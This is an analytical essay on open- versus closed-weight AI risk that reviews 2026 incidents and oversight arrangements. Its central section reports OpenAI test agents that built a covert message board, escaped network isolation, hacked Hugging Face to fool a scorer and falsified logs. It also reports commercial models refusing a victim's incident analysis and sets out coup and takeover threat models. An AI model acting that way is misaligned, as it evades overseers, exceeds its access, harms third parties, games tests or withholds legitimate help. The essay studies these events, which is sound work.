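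These reports cannot show whether attackers use open or closed models more, because misuse of open models is harder to observe. The provider of a closed model can read the requests, connect them to an account and publish what it learns. When someone runs an open model on a private machine, no outsider has a record of the requests. Investigators may see only the attack, which may look much the same whether a person, an open model or a closed one wrote the code.

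Suppose attackers carry out 100 operations with closed models and 100 with open ones. If providers detect and report 30% of the closed-model operations, and investigators identify the model in 1% of the open-model ones, the public will hear of 30 cases with closed models and one with an open model. The percentages are invented to illustrate that reported cases can differ greatly even when misuse is equal.

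The reported cases are not a fair sample of closed-model misuse either. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, and it can describe only attacks that involved its own service. It also has an interest in appearing vigilant.

Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that records of closed-model use deter attackers, because a hacker risks exposing his methods and targets even if he is caught only later. A group could avoid that risk by running GLM-5.2 on a single machine with eight high-end AI chips, and could also train away the model's refusals. Saxe expects a black market in access to such models, like the existing markets in stolen passwords and malware.

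He thinks the owners of closed models should offer them widely to defenders, even if some attackers also get access, because the owners can constantly monitor how the models are used. In his view, restricting Mythos Preview denied defenders the best tool while attackers gained a nearly comparable one, GLM-5.2, whose use nobody could monitor. CAISI's results suggest that he overstated how close GLM-5.2 was to Mythos Preview, but his objection applies better to GLM-5.3.

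Saxe may also have underestimated how willing attackers are to use models that are monitored. The groups in Anthropic's September report kept using Claude during the summer, after GLM-5.2 became available. They may have found Claude better or easier to use, or expected not to be caught. Anthropic's data end in August, about when GLM-5.3's weights appeared, so they provide almost no evidence of its effect. If attackers do move to open models, providers of closed models will see less misuse, and that decline could easily be mistaken for a fall in AI-assisted crime.

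### Proposals for managing open-weight releases

Tse and colleagues propose that developers choose how to release a model according to its risk. Developers would publish the weights if the risk remains broadly acceptable even after people modify the model. If the risk is tolerable only with further protections, they would stage or restrict the release. They would suspend release if the model crosses a red line, such as a specified level of help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

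To judge the risk, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would let them do and how well society can withstand the harm. The thresholds should be lower for open models, because the developer cannot rely on monitoring or bans. Tse and colleagues also want developers to test altered versions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so it is praising its own decision. The delay did let outside partners test the model before the irreversible step of publishing its weights. But the framework's own rule allows full publication only if the risk is acceptable from altered copies as well as from the original. Fasano and colleagues' results are evidence that GLM-5.3 may not have met that standard, at least for hacking.

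The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one at the same level needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only lighter checks. This could allow a dangerous model to be released after only light checks. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the model was well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits, but the public had never had unrestricted access to Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. How much a release adds to misuse depends on what attackers could already use, so Tse and colleagues' separate advice to compare each release with existing tools is a better guide.

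Once a model is released, they suggest watching public collections of altered models, sharing warnings between companies, and studying abuse of closed services for signs of what people may be doing with open models. They admit that these methods miss most private use. Someone who wants to limit the harm from GLM-5.3 now has to protect the targets by finding flaws, writing patches and getting users to install them, often using the same model as the attackers.

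## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: harm caused inside closed development

Critics of closed development fear that a company will not notice in time what its own models are doing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in private broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not learn that they were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

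### From the first sighting to the break-in

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the behaviour back to the spring. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run an impossible task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. While looking for a workaround, the agent left a file in an internal store of software packages that many agents shared. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board.

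The table follows OpenAI's account of the next two months.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Reached the public internet, partly with information from the board | A team saw an agent using the board, and some of the forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the package store during a hacking test | A monitoring tool raised an alarm; responders traced it to the test and the board, and advised that the test need not stop |
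| July 4–5 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found signs of the takeover, shut the store down and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 7–8 | Set up a new board and reached the internet again | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI system; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
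| July 19 | Took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | The monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff began stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI recognised its own agents, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

OpenAI's staff saw a first sign about 46 days before the break-in and received an alarm 14 days before it. On July 5 they had evidence that agents had taken over part of the company's infrastructure, and the tests were running again two days later.

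The two companies connected their investigations almost by chance. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

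The accounts disagree on several dates:

- **The start of the behaviour.** The narrative in OpenAI's report begins on May 8, but its list of events begins on April 20, when an agent first wrote a file to the package store.
- **OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face.** The Black Hat talk placed it on July 16, the report on July 17.
- **The start of the attack.** Hugging Face counts from July 9, because it includes the agents' preparations on other people's machines. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems from July 11.
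- **The first use of an outside machine.** The agents ran commands there from 04:01 on July 9 by Hugging Face's reckoning, but from 08:30 by OpenAI's.

These differences barely affect how long OpenAI took to recognise its agents. OpenAI's first public statement may have caused more confusion. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the models' anomalous activity. The team did discover some, but only on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

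### What about 1,200 agents were trying to do

On August 26 OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a joint review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The review found that about 1,200 agents had used the new board between July 8 and July 13. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

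The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and submit a code that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also given some agents far more time to reason than its customers get, and the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join the board.

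Wijk and colleagues concluded that, within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes without solving the tasks. But the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had cheated, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Hugging Face instead inferred from its records that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The first explanation has better support, because Wijk and colleagues had the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked, while Hugging Face could see only their actions.

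The reviewers also found from the records that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway to help the others. By contrast, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, wrote in July that the agents had not known they were hacking and were just completing a task. Some agents falsified the recorded output of their commands, which affected about 7% of the records. All the cases the reviewers found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. Investigators who rely on such records still have to consider that a capable model may have altered them.

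About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, though it ran with reduced safeguards in the attack. The internal model was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and better at working with other agents. OpenAI had never intended to release it, so restricting public access to dangerous models could not have prevented most of this activity.

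### The damage

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, which appeared to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related test. It found no changes to the models and datasets that the public uses.

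Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. An employee who helped write its technical account told Forlini that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. The agents also used leaked credentials to get into accounts on other services and ran code on a machine belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

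The known harm is smaller than in some of the deliberate attacks people carried out with Claude over the same months, but one incident is a poor guide to how much harm such incidents cause on average. The agents had enough access to do much worse, and OpenAI had not ensured in advance that they would be restrained in using destructive commands.

### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

People at OpenAI saw the warnings but did not act on them strongly enough. This differs from the failure that critics of closed development expect, in which a small staff misses serious flaws. A team noticed the message board in May, and the responders on duty in June connected it with the hacking test. Yet OpenAI reports that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. The company concedes that "some early signals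 identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI's testers had also felt that something was off about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway. In both cases, somebody inside had a relevant doubt, but the people who could have stopped the work either did not hear it or were not persuaded.

Three features of internal testing made the warnings easier to miss:

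- **Fewer safeguards.** Customers' requests pass through filters that block dangerous hacking. OpenAI switches these off in some tests in order to measure a model's full ability. It later found that its ordinary product settings could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.
- **Less monitoring.** OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but mainly for agents that helped its staff write code. It had paid less attention to training and tests.
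- **Few users.** Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the internal model, so few people were in a position to notice anything strange about it.

Defenders of closed development argue that keeping a model on the developer's servers allows the developer to use filters, monitoring and bans. Those safeguards protect the public from misuse by customers. During these tests, OpenAI had complete control of the model, but it had turned some of the safeguards off and had not applied others to the agents.

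The delay also affected the next model. According to Willison, OpenAI began training the persistent model on June 11, and the model had access to the same package store and the messages earlier agents had left there. Agents running on that model created the new board on July 8, a day after the tests restarted. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings in ways nobody intended and had sometimes been rewarded for it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and earned full credit. If OpenAI had investigated the board thoroughly in May, it might have found and corrected this behavior before it trained the model that led the attack.

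OpenAI writes that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for. An alert alone would not have been enough, since the June alarm reached staff who let the test continue. A more relevant change is a new rule that gives the responsible teams 30 minutes after the monitors page them to establish that the alarm is false. If they don't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

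### Commercial models refused to help the victim

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes an unexpected problem the company had when using AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading models through commercial services, which meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable, which had refused a large part of the work.

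The team switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Z.ai had released a month earlier, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would usually have expected. None of the stolen credentials in the records left the company during the analysis.

The quality of the analysis mattered because a company has to know which passwords and keys an intruder holds so that it can replace them. The agents had disguised much of what they sent, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. The team found the rest by decoding the traffic with GLM-5.2's help.

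In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) finds it striking that an American company's model did the harm and a Chinese open model helped to repair it. The episode also shows a benefit of open weights that the earlier inequality leaves out. F, the harm from unrepaired flaws, covers only faults in the closed model itself. A defender who cannot use a closed model to investigate an attack suffers a separate loss, which belongs on the same side of the inequality as F.

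The size of that loss is hard to judge. Forlini describes the refusals as happening while Hugging Face fought the attack, but according to the company's own disclosure, they happened while it was analyzing the records. Nothing published shows that the refusals let the agents stay in its systems longer. Hugging Face had detected the break-in with the help of other AI tools. If GLM-5.2 had not existed, it could probably have used an older open model, though with slower or poorer results.

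Closed developers could also solve part of the problem without publishing weights, for example through Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals. But a company would have to join before an attack for this to help, and it would still have to send its stolen passwords to an outside provider. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model they can run on their own machines in advance. It adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

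The same freedom helps attackers. If GLM-5.2 will analyse malicious code for a victim, it will do the same for a criminal. On July 16 Hugging Face could not tell whether the intruder was using an open-weight model or had bypassed a closed model's safeguards.

### Whether secrecy or poor security caused the delay

An open-weight developer could have made most of the same mistakes, including setting impossible tasks, isolating its agents badly and ignoring an alarm. Such developers also train and test their models privately before publishing anything, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

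Hugging Face shows that openness does not guarantee good security. Several of its security systems raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them in time, according to noze. One stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights over several groups of servers because it was misconfigured. Even so, Hugging Face detected the agents and cut off their access on July 13, about two and a half days after they first obtained confidential data from its servers. OpenAI took nine days from that point to realise that its agents were responsible.

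The comparison is imperfect because Hugging Face was looking for intruders on its own network, while OpenAI would have had to notice traffic leaving a test. Hugging Face's internal systems are also as private as any other company's. OpenAI's delay therefore looks more like a failure of security and management than a direct result of keeping the weights secret.

Publishing the weights would not have revealed the flaw in time either. According to Willison, OpenAI began training the persistent model less than four weeks before its agents built the new board. No open-weight developer would have published an unfinished research model in that time, let alone given outsiders long enough to study it. Most of the harm would have happened whether or not OpenAI later released the model, so it is little reason to release weights, but it is a reason to let somebody outside the company see what happens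 during development.

Secrecy still mattered because it removed a second chance to catch the error. When OpenAI's responders decided in June that the test could continue, nobody outside the company knew there was anything to question. On July 6 OpenAI reported the flaw in its package store to JFrog, which makes the store's software. JFrog could then repair its product, but the problem was also that OpenAI's agents were looking for such flaws and telling one another about them.

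### What outsiders with access could have seen

Anyone who read the agents' notes and reasoning would have understood that the agents were communicating without permission. One of the first notes in the package store read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In July, an agent that came across the new board wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

Finding them among everything else would have been harder. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the part of the store that held the main board contained about 20 million files and folders. The three reviewers reconstructed the attack in six days at OpenAI's offices, but they knew when it had happened and which agents to look for. They also spent about $400,000 in free computing credits on AI systems that read the records. An outsider who checked a random sample in May would have been much less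 likely to find them.

Still, OpenAI's own team had already found the board by then, so outsiders might have contributed most by judging the finding differently. The staff who let the test run were dealing with an odd result in a routine exercise, and their colleagues wanted the results. A reviewer with no stake in the test might have insisted on a pause, though this is a guess, and it depends on the reviewer having the right to take the matter to senior managers or a regulator.

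The August reviewers had no such powers. OpenAI chose the period, which began on June 26, so the events of May fell outside it. The review also did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, although the reviewers write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They accepted no payment. They could not query the internal model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers.

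The reviewers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The reviewers caught it making errors and often adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

A fuller investigation would try to find which part of the training caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would remove it. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Without such an investigation, outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account of the causes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, though Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI told them to use only the intended flaw and threatened to fail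 them for any other approach.

Much of the pressure for disclosure came from people without access. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. CyberScoop reports that fifteen state attorneys general demanded more details and that Alabama's issued a subpoena. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under the American computer crime law. He compared the case with the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped and spread across the early internet in 1988. These demands came after Hugging Face noticed and announced the attack. If the agents had attacked a victim that did neither, the public would have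 depended on OpenAI to discover the attack and admit it.

### If anyone could run an equally capable model

If OpenAI had published the internal model's weights, researchers could have given it impossible tasks and studied how it behaved, which they cannot do now. But thousands of other people could also have run it, many with weaker isolation than OpenAI's and no monitoring.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each organisation running such agents has a 2% chance each year of losing control of them and harming someone else. If one company runs them, an incident is unlikely in any given year. If 200 organisations do, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 98%, and the average is four a year. However, few organisations could afford to run tens of thousands of agents for days as OpenAI did, and a smaller group would have been less likely to achieve so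 much.

Control of the weights also made the response possible, because a developer that had published them could have shut down only its own copies. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by July 23, and it locked the weights away. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the internal model and others derived from it. It still found one more version on July 29 and shut it down.

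An open release would also have given the model to deliberate attackers. OpenAI expects them to adopt groups of cooperating agents and to use them more skilfully than its own agents did by accident. The release would therefore have added misuse to the accidents, which would have become more common as more people ran the model. The incident is strong evidence that closed development can be dangerous, but it gives little reason to think that releasing this model would have been safer.

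### Incidents at other companies, and the pauses

Other developers' models also attacked real systems during tests. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said theirs had done so before release, according to Axios. Anthropic made its announcement on July 30. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

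The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face three days after it ended, and of OpenAI's part in it five days after that. The earliest of Anthropic's tests became public only after three months or more. Anthropic made its disclosure nine days after OpenAI's admission, which may have encouraged Anthropic to check its records or publish what it already knew. These cases make it unlikely that OpenAI is the only company to have failed in this way. They don't show how common such failures are, because outsiders can't count the ones that developers have missed or kept to themselves.

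OpenAI's response affected more than the model that had led the attack. In August it announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), and delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra. It also removed the package store from its test systems, restricted the agents' network access and extended its monitoring of their reasoning to training and tests.

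A closed developer can stop work in this way within days. OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough to start again, and the only outside reviewers to publish their findings had agreed not to examine its remedies.

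## Unreleased models: concentrated control and outside evaluators

OpenAI never meant to release the research model whose agents attacked Hugging Face. AI companies also use other models only internally for months, for ordinary work such as writing code and running experiments for the next model. Outsiders cannot test a model during this period, even if the company later sells it or publishes its weights.

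### How unreleased models speed up research

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, examined this practice in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They expected the strongest models to work inside the companies first, with AI research among their most valuable jobs. The danger they describe builds up in stages:

1. A company trains a model that is good at AI research and puts it to work there.
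2. With its help, the company builds the next model sooner, and that model helps even more.
3. The internal models pull ahead of the released ones. Outsiders, who judge progress by the products they can use, do not notice.
4. People check less of the work as AI does more of it. A model with a hidden fault could pass the fault on to its successor, or the company's leaders could gain abilities that no competitor or government can match.

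They wanted companies to extend their safety policies to internal use, limit who may use the strongest models and for what purposes, and share some information with governments.

In 2025 this was mostly a forecast, but there is now evidence for the first three stages. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. By early November, Model 2 had been finished for at least three months, and the public still could not use it.

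The fourth stage is partly the companies' own plan. Piper (2026) points out in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to do most of the work of developing better AI, with people eventually reading the results. She concludes that human oversight must shrink as this happens. Companies can have other AI systems check the work, as OpenAI now does with its agents' reasoning, but people then have to trust those systems.

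### How a small group could use AI to take power

The inequality at the start used C for the harm from concentrating control in a few hands. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, describe an extreme form of it in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who seizes a country today needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. Advanced AI could remove that check:

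1. A few people in a company or government gain control of AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials, hackers and strategists.
2. They make the AI loyal to themselves. A head of state might do this openly, by ordering the army to adopt systems that obey him. A company's leaders might do it secretly, by training a hidden loyalty into a model that the government later buys.
3. If one company is far ahead, its leaders may also be the only people with certain abilities in hacking, weapons design or persuasion, so nobody else can counter them.
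4. The group replaces the people who might have refused, and then takes over.

Nobody has observed such a coup, and the last step requires AI, and probably robots, far more capable than today's. The earlier steps are easier to believe, because a few people in each company already decide who may use its strongest model and with which safeguards. A company can also change how a model treats its users without telling them. According to Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Anthropic adopted a policy in 2026 that could silently worsen its product's answers to people who seemed to be training competing models. It reversed the policy after researchers objected. This was very far from a coup, but users could not have detected the change from the answers alone.

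Davidson and colleagues want developers to let auditors search models for hidden loyalties, share the strongest abilities among several independent bodies, and train models to refuse to help with a coup. None of these measures requires a company to publish weights.

### Whether open weights would spread the power

Open weights would weaken a company's exclusive control if the published models were nearly as good as its secret ones and outsiders could afford to run them at a similar scale. Neither condition is currently met.

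Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight model and expects this gap to continue. The British government has a similar estimate of four to seven months for hacking capabilities. Neither figure includes any further lead from models that companies have not released.

A lead of fixed length also matters more when progress speeds up. If a company doubles its rate of progress, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a one-year lead did before, unless the developers of open models speed up too.

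The other obstacle is unequal computing power. Suppose a company can run 100,000 copies of a model at once and a university can run 100. Publishing the weights gives both the same model, but the company still has a thousand times as much AI labour. The university could usefully study the model for faults or hidden loyalties, but it could not compete with the company's research. People planning a coup would presumably also use an unpublished version.

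Several proposals try to spread access further. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) calls for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He thinks this would slow the leading companies. But the law would exempt internal and research models, so a company could comply by keeping its best model for its own research, which would hide more of its development.

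The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading companies the protection from antitrust law that they want in order to cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give the public better models to build on, but it would not open the companies' internal work to anyone.

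Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants a research commons, a shared institution with public and philanthropic money, large amounts of computing power and access to the leading models. Top researchers could then work at the frontier without joining a closed company. He does not ask for openness at all costs, but he makes a broader form of the critics' safety argument, that medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He admits that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, and hopes that its researchers, having less money, would find methods that the companies overlook.

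The commons would help most by giving independent experts the means to test large models, which open weights alone do not provide. It would not let them see what a company runs internally unless the company gave them access or a government required it to.

On November 24, danielms (2026) argued in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that both sides of the dispute over open weights are focused on the wrong danger. He thinks the most pressing danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever stronger successors until nobody can contain them. He writes that today's open models are too weak for this and that the groups using them lack the computing power. He therefore wants the law to stop frontier development and sees no need to ban open weights. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models.

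His reasons are fairly convincing for self-improvement, but they do not cover hacking, where GLM-5.3 has already given attackers something new. They also count against open weights as a remedy. If open models are too weak and their users have too little computing power to start runaway self-improvement, those users would also struggle to keep up with a company that does start it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

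A company can give outsiders access to its internal work without publishing anything. In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours, according to Gold.

In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish when negotiating the details, to protect their trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* recounts that Anthropic had become more open in the talks by October 15, when it announced its terms.

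Six employees of METR, which had helped to review the Hugging Face attack, received Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may object to these in public if it does not reveal the redacted content.

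Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic plans two lower ones:

- **Middle level.** Evaluators receive less information than METR but may publish without approval, subject to similar redactions.
- **Lowest level.** Evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

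UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Unlike Anthropic, however, a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot send them away. According to UA.News, OpenAI has only promised to introduce something similar.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test some of their internal models and read the models' written reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report. The September promises extended this practice, and the main change at Anthropic is that the evaluators stay on.

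### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

On November 5 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study so far of how a leading company uses its own models. It examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration is due to AI, and whether anything is likely to stop it. The study came from a project that Anthropic and METR had begun before Amodei's essay and that was separate from the embedded evaluators' work.

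METR's staff worked on the study of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, internal surveys, and records of how much the company used AI. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports, from METR's account, that Anthropic refused a small number of requests and kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews.

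The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general ability. METR estimated how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, then divided the later rate by the earlier one. If scores rose by 10 points a year before and 19 after, the acceleration is 1.9.

| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
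| METR's main estimate, with those models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

Based on this and the private evidence, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

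METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the present acceleration. It guesses, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On those figures, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. People still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

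Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally. For example, if coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project runs only about 1.8 times as fast.

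METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. The index may also overstate the acceleration, because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. But METR may have underestimated how much further automation will speed up the work.

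The result supports Apollo's concern that outsiders can underestimate progress if they look only at released models. It does not show that the acceleration has caused harm. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

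### What the public could not check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could state its broad conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and indicate which findings depended on that material. METR concedes that readers must trust its judgement more than they should have to on such an important question.

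Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he gave two reasons for them: the information is commercially sensitive, and it could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that METR is worried about. The second reason is a difficulty for any kind of openness, because a paper that explains exactly why a company's research has sped up would help the public judge the risk but also help competitors add to it. However, this reason also gives a company a safety argument for withholding whatever it would want to keep secret anyway.

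The redactions prevent outsiders from settling a dispute over the study. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind doubted the study. Some complained of a lack of rigour, which Ball attributes largely to the redactions. Others thought the progress came from spending on computing power, which is growing even faster than the models' abilities. METR rejects faster growth in training computing power as the cause, but readers cannot see all the figures behind that judgement. Ball opposes letting AI direct the development of its successors without real human control, but he also objects to treating every use of AI in AI research as an example of this.

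Even so, METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, putting the central estimate just below two and calling it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody could have found this discrepancy by studying a model's weights, because it concerns the company's research and how it described that research publicly.

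Anthropic made another disclosure in an investor filing for its planned share sale. According to Ball, the company warned a few days before METR's report that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The sale also makes it hard to tell which way Anthropic would have wanted METR's estimate to err, because evidence of fast progress may please investors but alarm regulators.

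### A few chosen reviewers compared with many

The two kinds of scrutiny differ in more than the number of people involved.

| | METR inside Anthropic | Anyone, after an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Six embedded staff; the equivalent of two and a half for the November study | No fixed limit, but few can run the largest models |
| What they can examine | Internal systems, data and staff, with some exceptions | The released weights, usually without the training data |
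| Independence | Anthropic chooses the evaluator and grants the access | Nobody has to choose or admit them |
| Freedom to publish | Conclusions, but not all the evidence | Everything they find |
| Timing | During development | Only after release |

METR's clearest advantage is its timing. It published a week after its work at Anthropic ended, when some of the models it had studied were still unreleased and the public could not yet examine them. It also had more access than the weights alone would provide, which matters because the auditors who found Anthropic's planted flaw used the training data to find it.

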